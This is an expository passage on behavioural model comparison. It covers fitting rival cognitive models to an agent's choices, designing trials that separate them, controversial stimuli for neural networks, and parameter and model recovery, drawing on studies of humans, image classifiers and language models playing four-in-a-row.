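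Almudévar and Ortega tested the prediction on image classifiers trained to sort pictures into 100 classes, which also belong to 20 broader groups. For pairs of networks, they measured how well one network's hidden layer could replace the other's after a simple transformation, first on the 100 classes and then on the 20 groups, without retraining the hidden layers. By this measure, the pairs were at least as similar on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes, apart from rare exceptions among pairs that were already very similar, which the researchers attribute to noise in fitting the transformation. Across all their experiments, which covered 58 trained models and 12,459 pairs of layers, pairs with highly similar representations were reliably also highly similar in function, but many functionally similar pairs had low representational similarity. All the models were image networks, none were transformers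 (the design behind current language models), and every comparison was between networks of the same general type.

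## Building rival models of the agent and choosing trials that separate them

Once an analyst knows that the available tests could settle a question about an agent's features, they have to turn each possible answer into a model that predicts the agent's choices. "The agent uses colour" predicts nothing until the analyst also specifies how strongly the agent favours red, how consistently it acts on that preference, and whether the preference changes with experience.

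### From a claim about features to a prediction

The part of a candidate that gives each option a value can have up to three components:

1. The features are the properties of the input that the candidate takes into account, such as colour.
2. A combining rule turns the features into a value for each option, usually by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results.
3. A search or learning process changes those values. Search works out where each option would lead. Learning adjusts the values after each outcome, for example by replacing the value V of red objects with V + α(r − V) when a red object brings a reward r, where α sets the speed of learning.

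The data test these components and the choice rule together, as Anderson argued about representations and the processes that act on them. Suppose an analyst uses only conflict trials, each with a red square and a blue circle, but the red square is on the left in 90% of them. The agent ignores both colour and shape and picks the left-hand object with probability 0.8, so it will choose red on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of trials. After 100 trials, the colour candidate will be ahead of the shape candidate by about 12 units of log-likelihood on average, which means odds of more than 100,000 to 1 for a feature the agent doesn't use. This happens because the combining rule has no term for side. Adding that term to both candidates would fix the problem, as would putting the red square on each side equally often.

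To find out which part of a candidate explains its success, analysts change one part at a time and keep the rest fixed.

### The four-in-a-row model

One of the most detailed models of this kind comes from van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They studied people playing a variant of noughts and crosses on a four-by-nine board, where the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so players have far more room to plan than in common laboratory tasks such as the two-step task, where each trial has two successive choices.

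The model chooses a move as follows:

1. It counts patterns on the board. For each player it looks for two connected pieces, two unconnected pieces, three in a row and four in a row, and it ignores any pattern that the opponent has already blocked. A fifth feature measures how close each player's pieces are to the centre.
2. It combines the counts into a value. Each feature has a weight, and the opponent's total is subtracted from the player's own. A factor C rescales the patterns of whoever is about to move, because three in a row wins immediately for that player, while the other player's three can still be blocked.
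3. It overlooks some patterns. Before each move, the model drops each pattern from its calculations with probability δ, which imitates a lapse of attention.
4. It searches ahead. The model values the board that would follow each legal move and discards any move whose value is more than a threshold θ below the best. It then follows the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and expands the position at the end of that line in the same way. Computer scientists call this best-first search.
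5. It passes the new values back up the tree. A position takes the value of the best continuation for the player whose turn it is.
6. It stops and moves. After each round of search there is a probability γ that the search ends, and the model plays the move with the highest value. With a small probability λ it skips the whole procedure and moves at random.

For example, suppose the model has two possible moves, with values of 2.3 and 1.8. It expands the first and finds that the opponent has replies leading to positions worth 5.2, 4.8 and 0.3. The opponent would choose the last of these, so the value of the first move falls from 2.3 to 0.3. The second move now has the higher value, so the search turns to it.

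The model's choices vary because it overlooks patterns, stops searching at random times, occasionally moves at random, and adds normally distributed noise to every valuation, not because of a softmax. The researchers fixed the size of this noise at 1. If they had let it vary, multiplying the noise, the weights and the threshold by the same number would have left every choice unchanged, so no record of moves could have determined them separately. The remaining ten parameters are the five weights, C, θ, γ, δ and λ.

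Each move depends on so many hidden random events that the researchers could not calculate the likelihood of a player's moves from a formula. They estimated it by simulation instead, running the model repeatedly on each position the player had faced until it made the same move. The more attempts this took, the lower the estimated likelihood. Fitting the model to one participant took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

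With parameters fitted to each of 40 players, the model predicted 40.8% of moves not used in the fitting, far above the rate for choosing an empty square at random. It also predicted the players' choices better than a model that always made an objectively correct move, which suggests that it captured something of how individual people decide, not just which moves are good. After comparing it with 22 alternatives that removed, replaced or added a part, the researchers concluded that a feature-based value function, a tree search and a mechanism for oversights were all essential.

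The fitted search also predicted data not used to fit it. Its size on each move correlated with how long players took (0.35 on average), and the squares it visited resembled the squares where players looked (0.54). These measurements are evidence about the steps of the process, the kind of evidence Pylyshyn recommended for separating systems with identical outputs.

Even so, some conclusions depend on parts of the model that the moves cannot test. The researchers defined planning depth as the length of the line of play that the model considers best, and estimated that people plan four to six moves ahead, more than the players reported or earlier studies had found. The estimate fell when they added a rule that ends the search once further work is unlikely to change the decision. They could not determine the threshold for that rule from choices alone, so the moves do not show how far ahead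 people plan.

The evidence that people plan further ahead with practice is much stronger. Estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session over five sessions, and stronger players planned further ahead in every version of the model where the researchers could measure depth. The researchers say they cannot, in theory, rule out that people use board patterns that none of these versions includes.

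### Fitting the same kind of model to language models

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this framework to study how language models choose moves in the same game. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering, and in a board game that text often covers moves, replies and counter-replies. Chen and colleagues could therefore read a version of the search in the text, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues, who studied people, had to infer it from the moves.

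In a tournament among 27 language models, each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen came from companies that provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis used the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete reasoning traces. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves mentioned in it. A person also converted 140 traces by hand, and the resulting trees had an average similarity to GPT-5's of 0.956 on a scale from 0 to 1.

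The researchers gave every candidate the same features and weighted sum, and a softmax as the choice rule. The candidates differed in which moves they considered and how they valued them:

| Candidate | Moves considered | Value of each move |
|---|---|---|
| No-tree | Every legal move | Value of the board immediately after the move |
| Myopic | First moves in the trace | Value of the board immediately after the move |
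| Full-tree | First moves in the trace | Value passed back from the ends of the tree, assuming best play by both sides |
| Discount | First moves in the trace | A mixture of the immediate and passed-back values, with weight γ on the passed-back value |

Here γ is a weight, unrelated to the stopping probability in the human model. Suppose a move leads to a board worth 2, and the trace considers two replies, leading to boards worth 3 and −1. The myopic candidate gives the move a value of 2. The full-tree candidate gives it −1, because the opponent would choose the second reply. With γ = 0.5, the discount candidate gives it 0.5.

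One language model produced too few usable trees, which left 13 models. The myopic candidate fitted all 13 better than the full-tree candidate did. On turns where the two candidates predicted different moves and one was right, the myopic candidate was right 1,236 times and the full-tree candidate 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every language model, which made the discount candidate nearly the same as the myopic one. In van Opheusden and colleagues' data on people, tree search had consistently fitted better.

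Chen and colleagues checked this result in two ways. First, they simulated choices from the full-tree and myopic candidates and refitted both. For 12 of the 13 language models, the fitting procedure identified the correct candidate whichever one had generated the choices. It failed for the model with the least data, 211 turns. Second, they replaced the features, which had been chosen to describe human play and might value positions deep in the tree poorly, putting the full-tree candidate at a disadvantage. The new features counted how many pieces each player had in every line of four squares. The myopic candidate still fitted better for all 13 models, although γ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three of them.

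For the third piece of evidence, the researchers deleted parts of traces from three language models, gave each edited trace back to the model and recorded whether the model changed its move. They always deleted the paragraphs announcing the final decision, which by itself changed at most 2.1% of moves. When they also deleted everything about the chosen move, the three models changed 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of their moves. Putting back only the paragraphs that discussed first moves reduced these rates to 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring paragraphs about the opponent's replies made hardly any further difference.

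Chen and colleagues concluded that language models write out deep lookahead but fail to act on it. Both the fits and the intervention indicate that deeper parts of the written tree had little influence on these models' moves. The broader claim that the models decide without looking ahead is less secure. The myopic candidate scores the board after the agent's own move, and one of its features is an unblocked three in a row for the opponent, so it can avoid a move that allows an immediate loss without searching. A network might also work out consequences internally without writing them down, and neither the trees nor the deletions would show this. The full-tree candidate assumes best play by both sides, so its poorer fit is evidence only against that way of using the tree.

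The myopic candidate's win over the no-tree candidate, which the researchers took as evidence that the trees help predict moves, should also be interpreted cautiously. The instructions for building a tree said to include the move finally chosen, and the researchers excluded turns where it was missing. The myopic candidate therefore picked from a short list that always contained the right answer, while the no-tree candidate had to pick from every empty square.

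The language models in the tournament also date from 2025 or earlier, and the full reasoning was unavailable for some of them, including the strongest. Newer models may use their written lookahead differently.

### Inferring what an agent fails to distinguish

In both of these studies, the candidate models share a set of features and differ mainly in their search. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) treats the features themselves as unknown. Its method uses an agent's mistakes to infer which properties of a situation the agent cannot perceive, called its blind spots.

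Each candidate has two parts. A list b contains a 1 for every property that the agent cannot perceive and a 0 for every property that it can. A noise level η gives the probability that the agent acts at random. The candidate first removes the properties marked in b from the true situation. The agent then fills the gaps with assumptions, so a colour-blind agent might treat every object as green, and takes the best action for the situation it believes it is in. The method starts with a prior probability for each b and η and updates it using the recorded actions:

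P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) · P(η) · ∏ᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) · π*(aᵢ | s, η)

Here oᵢ is what the agent perceives on occasion i, aᵢ is the action it takes, and s is a complete situation it might believe it is in. The term π* is the probability of aᵢ if the agent follows the best policy for s with noise η. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the result must still be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

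The method works because blind spots and noise produce different patterns of error. Suppose an agent should collect green objects and leave red ones, but it meets ten of each and collects them all. If it can see colour but acts at random 40% of the time, it makes the right choice with probability 0.8, so the probability of this record is 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 90 million. If it is colour-blind, assumes that everything is green and acts at random 10% of the time, it collects each object with probability 0.95, so the probability of the record is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. All of the agent's errors involve red objects, whereas noise would spread them over both colours.

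Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent with a similar task. The agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid with one object, could not tell red from green, and acted at random 10% of the time (its noise level). From 100 recorded actions, the method assigned a probability of 70% to the correct list of blind spots. It estimated noise much less accurately, with 40%, the highest value the researchers allowed, as the most probable level. Including noise in the candidates was still worthwhile, because when the researchers raised the agent's noise to 30% but fixed the candidates' noise at 1%, the method attributed the random actions to extra blind spots that the agent did not have.

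In another test, people had to prepare dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of the recorded actions were errors, and fewer than a third of those involved salt or sugar. The method identified exactly the right pair of blind spots about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess.

These results depend on the analyst knowing the right action in every situation. Otherwise, the agent that collected all twenty objects might see colour but want every object regardless. The method also cannot distinguish a property that the agent fails to perceive from one that its network encodes but does not use. It identifies only the distinctions that affect the agent's choices, so calling the missing ones "blind spots" requires knowledge from another source. In the grid, the researchers had that knowledge because they had made the agent colour-blind.

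### How much evidence a trial provides

Good candidate models are of little use if the trials do not separate them. In the colour-or-shape example, each conflict trial provides an average of 0.83 nats of evidence (units based on the natural logarithm), so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 4 conflict trials. If only one trial in ten is a conflict trial, reaching those odds takes about 36 trials.

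Individual experiments vary around these averages. Each choice of the red square over the blue circle multiplies the odds in favour of colour by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each choice of the blue circle divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, four conflict trials with a colour-user will give odds of 256 to 1 in favour of colour about 41% of the time and 16 to 1 another 41% of the time. In the remaining 18%, the odds are even or favour shape. An analyst could instead keep running trials until one candidate leads by at least 20 to 1. That takes 4.8 trials on average and ends with the wrong candidate about once in 65 experiments.

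Conflict trials provide less evidence when the agent is noisy. If it picks its favoured object with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, each conflict trial provides only 0.08 nats, and the expected number of trials rises from 4 to 37. The original agent would need about as many if only one trial in ten were a conflict trial. Similar candidates are also harder to separate. An agent that gives colour and shape equal weight chooses each object half the time on conflict trials, and telling it apart from a colour-user that picks its favoured object with probability 0.8 takes about 16 of them.

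These figures assume that the analyst knows which candidate is true. In a real experiment the analyst has to average over what might be true, using the current probability of each candidate. The expected information gain from a trial x is

H[Σₘ P(m) · p(c | m, x)] − Σₘ P(m) · H[p(c | m, x)]

where m is a candidate, c is the agent's choice, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the analyst's total uncertainty about the choice, and the second is the part that would remain even if the analyst knew which candidate was true. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing. With equal belief in colour and shape, a conflict trial has a gain of 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. A trial on which the candidates agree has a gain of zero, however unpredictable the agent's choice is.

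In an adaptive design, the analyst recalculates this gain after every choice and uses it to pick the next trial. Suppose a third candidate is that the agent chooses whatever is on the left. A trial with a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right separates shape from colour and side, which both predict that the agent will choose the red square. Once the agent's choices have made shape improbable, more trials of this type add almost no information. The analyst then moves the red object to the right, so that colour and side make different predictions.

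Van Opheusden and colleagues used the same quantity to choose test positions in advance. They asked people to pick between two moves in positions where the choice would reveal as much as possible about the model's parameters. A model fitted to each player's ordinary games predicted 58.6% of these choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The model beat chance by much more in ordinary games, which is compatible with this result because the test positions were deliberately difficult.

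Information gain is calculated using only the candidate models that the analyst supplied. A trial on which they all agree therefore scores zero, even though the agent's choice on that trial might show that they are all wrong. An analyst who uses only the most informative trials may identify the best candidate quickly without discovering that it is a poor one. Including some trials that were not chosen for information gain guards against this.

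### Images that make networks disagree

When the candidates are neural networks, an analyst usually cannot tell by inspection where their predictions differ. Networks that classify images accurately agree on most ordinary images, because each usually gives the correct label. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, which works because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. Its answers on ordinary photographs could match people's very closely, although people use completely different features.

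Their solution was to generate images on which two networks disagree. In these experiments people are the agents and the networks are the candidates. To make network A see a 7 and network B see a 3, a computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the score

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A assigns to a 7 being present. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if A confidently sees a 7 and no 3, while B confidently sees a 3 and no 7. A person who looks at the result cannot agree with both networks. The researchers regarded expected information gain as the ideal criterion but found it hard to apply to large networks without strong assumptions.

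One study tested nine networks trained on handwritten digits by showing 30 people 100 ordinary digits and 720 images, each made so that two of the networks would label it differently. When both networks were discriminative, meaning that they had learned only to map images to labels, people often saw no digit at all, which counts against both. A generative network, which learns what the images of each digit look like, best predicted people's answers. In a similar experiment with small colour photographs, a hybrid of the two types predicted best.

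No network predicted people's answers as well as other people's answers did. The ranking of the networks also changed with the kind of image, and on ordinary digits the discriminative networks predicted people's answers better than the winning generative one. The researchers pointed out that the true model should do best on every kind of image, so these reversals are evidence that none of the candidates was right.

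*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to larger networks. Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable against small changes to an image, and earlier studies had found that it makes some aspects of a network's vision more like that of humans and other primates. The researchers asked whether four networks trained this way also divide images into categories as people do.

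The search used an image generator, which kept the results recognisable as objects, and an evolutionary algorithm that needed only the networks' output probabilities. An analyst could therefore use the same procedure on a closed model that reports these probabilities. The search produced 1,008 images, each of which made two networks confidently choose different categories. For each image, ten of the 60 participants chose between the two categories.

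Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to divide it from another network. The average of the four had to be 50%, because every answer matched one network in the pair and contradicted the other, but one network could have done much better than the rest. When the researchers used one of the networks to simulate people's answers, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. Other people's majority answers predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, so ambiguous images did not cause the networks' low agreement with people. The networks did no better on images that all ten people placed in the same category.

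The same four networks scored 64.6% to 72.0% on images designed to separate other pairs of networks. Another 17 robust networks that were not used to make the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A candidate can therefore look much better when tested only on images that target its rivals, so a fair comparison needs trials that target every candidate.

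Researchers can also choose inputs to separate claims about representational geometry. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used Bayesian experimental design to create sets of faces, then asked people to judge how different the faces looked. According to its abstract, very different networks often predict similar patterns of similarity for typical sets of images, so a typical set would have done little to separate them. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review that connects this work on disagreement between models with the theory of optimal experiments.

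### Cue-conflict tests

A cue-conflict test is a simpler way to create disagreement. The researcher chooses two features that normally occur together and builds inputs in which they point to different answers, as in the colour-or-shape conflict trial. In the best-known version for image classifiers, from 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People chose the category that matched the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, did so only about 22% of the time. Training the same type of network on pictures with altered textures raised its rate to about 81%, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

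More recent networks give different results. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators classified images by shape about as often as people do and made similar errors. But this test compares only one pair of features, so a human-like result would not show that a network categorises images as people do in general.

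The usual score, shape bias, also leaves out some of the evidence. It is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose a network sees 100 images and gives the shape's category for 10, the texture's category for 30 and an unrelated category for 60. Its shape bias is 25%, which suggests that it relies on texture, although most of its answers match neither cue. Reporting how often the answers match neither cue would show this.

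A cue-conflict test can also rank two features without showing how much the agent needs either. In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues removed or weakened shape, texture and colour one at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. They concluded that standard convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape, such as small sections of an outline, and are not inherently biased towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues' test had compared texture only with the shape of the whole object.

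## Testing the fitting method on simulated agents

A fitting procedure always selects a best-fitting candidate, even when the record is too short or noisy to support the choice. An analyst can test how far to trust the result by running the whole procedure on simulated agents whose features and parameters are known. If the procedure cannot identify the features of an agent built to match one of the candidates, the analyst has little reason to trust it with a real agent.

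### Recovering known parameters

Parameter recovery checks whether fitting returns the right parameter values when the analyst already has the right candidate. Wilson and Collins recommend the following steps in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*:

1. Choose values for the candidate's parameters and simulate an agent with those values in the planned experiment.
2. Fit the candidate to the simulated choices as if they came from a real agent.
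3. Repeat this many times with different values.
4. Plot the recovered values against the true ones. The points should lie close to the diagonal, with no tendency to fall above or below it.
5. Check whether the recovered values of different parameters are correlated with one another. If the true values were independent, a correlation means that the parameters trade off, so the fit can raise one and compensate by changing another.

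Poor recovery can come from too little data or from a bug in the code, which Wilson and Collins say is fairly likely. The search for the best-fitting values may also have stopped at a local maximum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Restarting the search from many points reduces that risk.

In the colour-or-shape example, a simulated colour-user with β = 1.39 picks its favoured object on an average of 40 trials out of 50. A count of 36 gives an estimated β of 0.94 and a count of 44 gives 1.99, and about nine simulations in ten fall within that range. Fifty trials therefore give only a rough estimate of β. When β is high, the method often cannot recover it at all. An agent with β = 5 picks its favoured object with probability 0.993, so it makes no errors in 50 trials in about 71% of simulations. The best-fitting β is then infinite, or whatever upper limit the analyst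 has set, and the same would happen if the true value were 10.

Wilson and Collins found similar limits in a simulated gambling task, in which an agent makes 1,000 choices between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The agent updates the value of the machine it chose at a learning rate α, then chooses again by softmax with inverse temperature β. Over 1,000 simulations, the recovered values of α and β agreed fairly well with the true ones, but recovery of both was worse when β was below 1 or above 10. When β is close to zero, the choices hardly depend on the learned values, so they contain little information about how the agent learned them.

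In the mixture of colour and shape, which adds a value of w for being red and 1 − w for being a circle, β and w can trade off against each other. On a conflict trial between a red square and a blue circle, the log-odds of choosing red are β(2w − 1), so an agent with β = 1.39 and w = 1 makes nearly the same choices on these trials as one with β = 2.77 and w = 0.75. On a trial with a red circle and a blue square, the log-odds of choosing red are β, so including some of these trials separates the two parameters. An experiment with only conflict trials would be ideal for deciding whether an agent uses colour or shape, but it could not measure a mixture of them.

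### Recovering the right candidate

In model recovery, the analyst simulates agents from each candidate model, fits every candidate to each simulated record, and enters the results in a confusion matrix.

Suppose a record has 50 trials, including five conflict trials. The colour and shape candidates make the same predictions on the other 45, so the method selects the candidate that correctly predicts more of the five. A colour-user picks the red object on at least three of the five with probability 0.94, and a shape-user picks the circle on at least three with the same probability.

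| Agent that made the choices | Colour candidate wins | Shape candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-user | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Shape-user | 0.06 | 0.94 |

With a real agent, the analyst knows which candidate won and wants to know what produced the choices. That is the reverse question, and Bayes' rule answers it:

P(shape-user | shape wins) = P(shape wins | shape-user) · P(shape-user) / P(shape wins)

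If half of all agents use shape, an agent for which shape wins is still a shape-user with probability 0.94. But suppose only 10% use shape. Out of 1,000 agents, shape will win for about 94 of the 100 shape-users and, by chance, for about 52 of the 900 colour-users. An agent for which shape wins is then a shape-user with probability 94/(94 + 52), or 0.64, and one for which colour wins is a colour-user with probability 0.99.

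These reversed probabilities make up the inversion matrix. Wilson and Collins calculate it by assuming that every candidate is equally common, so they only need to rescale the confusion matrix. An analyst who has better information about how common each kind of agent is should use it, but that information has to come from a source other than the record being fitted.

The inversion matrix also doesn't account for how much better one candidate fits than the other. If 10% of agents are shape-users and β is known to be 1.39, an agent that picks the circle on all five conflict trials is a shape-user with probability 0.99. The probability falls to 0.88 if it picks the circle on four trials and to 0.31 if it picks it on three. With three, the shape candidate still fits better, but the agent is more likely to be a colour-user.

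For the slot machines, Wilson and Collins compared five candidates:

- random choice, perhaps with a bias towards one machine
- staying with a machine after a payout and switching after a loss, with some noise
- learning the machines' values, as described above
- repeating recent choices regardless of payouts
- a combination of learning values and repeating choices

They simulated each candidate 100 times. When many of the simulated agents were noisy, the fitting procedure identified random choice every time but identified the combined candidate only 30% of the time. The inversion matrix gives the probability that the selected candidate had produced the data, which was only 54% for random choice but 97% for the combined candidate. The 54% implies that the procedure also selected random choice for about 85 of the 400 datasets from the other four candidates, because very noisy agents look random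 whatever they are doing. It selected the combined candidate for only about one of the 400 datasets that other candidates had produced.

### Choosing which agents to simulate

Recovery rates depend on the parameter values used in the simulations. When Wilson and Collins raised every β in the slot-machine example by 1, which removed the noisiest agents, the five candidate models became much easier to tell apart. They recommend using the range of values from fits to real data or, if there are none, the range in earlier studies. For a completely new model, they suggest using as wide a range as possible to find where recovery fails.

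Matching the simulated agents' noise to the real agent's is particularly important. If the real agent picks its favoured object with probability 0.6, the method picks the right candidate only about two times in three with five conflict trials. An analyst who had simulated agents with a probability of 0.8 would wrongly report a success rate of 94%.

Even "a wide range" of parameter values is ambiguous, because it depends on how the analyst writes the model. If the analyst draws β evenly from 0 to 10, 78% of simulated agents pick their favoured object more than 90% of the time. If the analyst instead draws the probability of picking the favoured object evenly from 0.5 to 1, the share falls to 20%, although the candidate model is the same. Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004), in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, avoided this by sampling parameters from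 Jeffreys' distribution, which gives the same simulated agents however the analyst writes the equations. They added that knowledge about plausible values may be more useful where it exists.

*Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2004) introduced a method that uses simulations to choose between two models. The analyst simulates many datasets from each model, fits both models to every dataset, and records the difference in fit. The analyst then fits both models to the real data and chooses the model whose simulations make the observed difference more likely. This method allows for the possibility that a flexible model might fit better even when its rival produced the data.

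The simulated parameters can come from a preset range or from fits to resampled versions of the real data. *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) compared these options using three models of forgetting in 54 combinations of sample size, noise and other conditions. Only the preset range corrected for the models' differing flexibility. Fitting the parameters to the real data rarely did better than choosing the model with the best fit, and often did worse. This is probably because the wrong model, once fitted to the data, produces behaviour similar to the right model's, so the two sets of simulations look alike. The result is compatible with Wilson and Collins's advice, which concerns the range of values across a dataset, usually one that includes many individuals. But an analyst with a log from only one agent should also simulate values beyond those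 that fit that log best.

### Choosing the number and kind of trials

Navarro and colleagues developed landscaping, a method for checking before data collection whether an experiment could distinguish two models. They simulated 1,000 datasets from one model, fitted both models to each dataset, and plotted the two log-likelihoods against each other. Both models fit the datasets near the diagonal about equally well, so only datasets far from it distinguish the models.

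They applied this to four formulas for how memory fades over time, including a hyperbolic curve and a sum of exponential curves, using the designs of 25 published experiments. With a design from 1925, the sum of exponentials fitted data simulated from it better than the hyperbolic curve did, by an average of 23.5 units of log-likelihood. On data simulated from the hyperbolic curve, the hyperbolic curve fitted better by only 4.5 units. Whether that experiment could separate the two formulas therefore depended on which was right.

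Across the 25 designs, the average separation between models correlated strongly with sample size (0.85) but not with the number of time points tested (−0.09). In 12 of the designs, no model outperformed another by more than 10 units on average, and some pairs of models needed a sample of more than 1,000.

More trials help only if the candidates make different predictions on them. In the colour-or-shape example, adding 1,000 trials with red circles and blue squares would leave the success rate at 94%, while replacing six of the original 45 trials with conflict trials would raise it to about 99%. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) similarly reports that, in simulations, stimuli chosen to make the models disagree led to the right model more often than randomly chosen ones, for all three kinds of stimuli tested.

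A particular record may be uninformative even when the average recovery rate is good. When Navarro and colleagues placed 77 real datasets on their landscapes, 70% to 81% were typical of both models, depending on which pair was compared. A few datasets fell outside the region that a model normally produces. Navarro and colleagues argue that the model is then probably a poor account of the data, even if it fits better than its rivals.

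The test's precision also depends on the number of simulations. If a candidate is selected for about half of the datasets simulated from it, 100 simulations give that rate to within about 10 percentage points, and 23 simulations give it to within about 20.

### Choosing a selection criterion

A comparison of raw log-likelihoods favours candidates with many parameters. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a model with one parameter for every choice, which would fit any record perfectly and predict nothing about a new one. Two common criteria penalise extra parameters:

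AIC = 2k − 2·LL

BIC = k·ln(T) − 2·LL

Here k is the number of parameters, LL is the highest log-likelihood the candidate can reach, and T is the number of trials. The candidate with the lowest score is selected. Under the Akaike information criterion (AIC), an extra parameter lowers the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the increase must be more than ln(T)/2, which is 1.96 for 50 trials and 3.45 for 1,000.

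BIC approximates the Bayesian evidence, which is the average probability that a candidate assigns to the data across all its parameter values. A candidate with many parameters can produce many different records, so this average will be low unless the candidate predicts the data well for most parameter values. AIC estimates how well the fitted candidate would predict new data. BIC is the more cautious choice if the main risk is finding a feature the agent doesn't use, while AIC is less likely to miss a feature with a small effect.

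An analyst can also fit the candidates to part of the record and test their predictions on the rest. *Cross-Validation* (2020), written for social scientists, points out that this method makes fewer assumptions than null-hypothesis testing. The method is straightforward if each choice is independent, but harder if the agent learns, because its later choices depend on earlier ones. It also uses up scarce data. If a record has five conflict trials and the analyst holds out a fifth of the record, the test portion will contain one conflict trial on average.

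Wilson and Collins recommend trying different criteria in the recovery test, because each is correct under different assumptions. The choice between AIC and BIC makes no difference when comparing the colour and shape candidates, which have one parameter each, but it matters once the analyst adds the mixture candidate, which has two.

### When a full model loses to its own parts

A model is nested in a larger one if it is the larger model with some parameters fixed. The colour candidate, for example, is the mixture with w fixed at 1. The larger model can always fit at least as well, so the smaller one can score better only because of the penalty for extra parameters.

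Suppose an agent gives colour and shape equal weight. In a record of 50 trials, it picks the red circle on 36 of the 45 ordinary trials and the red square on three of the five conflict trials. The mixture reaches a log-likelihood of −25.88, and the colour candidate reaches −26.35. Both AIC and BIC select colour because the mixture's improvement of 0.46 is too small. If the agent had picked the blue circle on three of the conflict trials instead, they would have selected shape. The mixture is the correct candidate, but if the agent picks the red circle on 36 ordinary trials, neither criterion selects the mixture, whatever the agent picks on the five conflict trials.

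Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*. In each trial of the task, a person's first choice usually leads to one of two situations but sometimes to the other, and a second choice may then earn money. In the full model, three mechanisms updated a person's beliefs about the payouts: beliefs changed more after surprising results, beliefs about chosen options faded over time, and beliefs about unchosen options also faded. Three smaller models each left out one of these mechanisms, and a fifth model used reinforcement learning instead.

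The researchers simulated 23 datasets from each model. The fitting procedure often misidentified the full model as the version without surprise or the version in which beliefs about chosen options did not fade. It always correctly identified the reinforcement-learning model, which was not part of the nested family.

The criteria then gave different results for the data from 23 real people. By BIC, the same two smaller models best described an estimated 35% and 44% of participants. By AIC, the full model best described an estimated 70%. The researchers chose the full model because the procedure had often misidentified it as one of the smaller models in the recovery test.

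The recovery test only partly supports this decision. It shows that a win for a smaller model is weak evidence against the full one, because people who used all three mechanisms would often produce such a win. But people who used only two would also produce it, so it is not evidence for the full model either. The researchers obtained similar results with the two smaller models, so their main conclusions did not depend on the choice.

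The study also shows that good parameter recovery does not guarantee good model recovery. Fitting reaction times as well as choices raised the correlation between true and recovered values in the full model from 0.41 to 0.89 for learning rates, and from 0.52 to 0.98 for the parameter that controls the effect of surprise. But it did little to help distinguish the full model from the smaller ones.

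A recovery test can be uninformative when one candidate model is nested inside another, because the larger model may predict the smaller one's choices almost perfectly. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a system that searches for cognitive models. Its developers tested the system by removing a known model from its starting set and checking whether it could find that model again from simulated data. They did not report results for one model because the starting set included a generalised version of it, which could already reach near-perfect accuracy.

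### Is it a mistake to prefer the simpler model?

Zhao, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease*, argue that failed recovery is not always an error. Any data that a simple model produces could also come from infinitely many models that are more complicated. A good method should choose the simple model, so it will appear to fail whenever the analyst has simulated the data with a complicated one. They also object to assuming that one of the models must be true. In their view, recovery tests are most useful before an experiment, when they serve the same purpose as a statistical power calculation.

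Their study compared seven models of how people remember an object's location after moving their eyes. The most complex model best explained the data from 42 healthy people. The researchers then simulated 16 datasets from each model and combined the evidence across each set of 16. The most complex model was not the best explanation of any set, including the one it had generated. The researchers found this reassuring because it meant that the comparison did not automatically favour that model.

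The result rules out a built-in advantage for that model. But the model almost never won in the simulations, so they cannot show how likely it is to be right when it does win. The real participants may have had parameter values unlike the simulated ones, as the researchers acknowledge, or used a process that none of the seven models describes.

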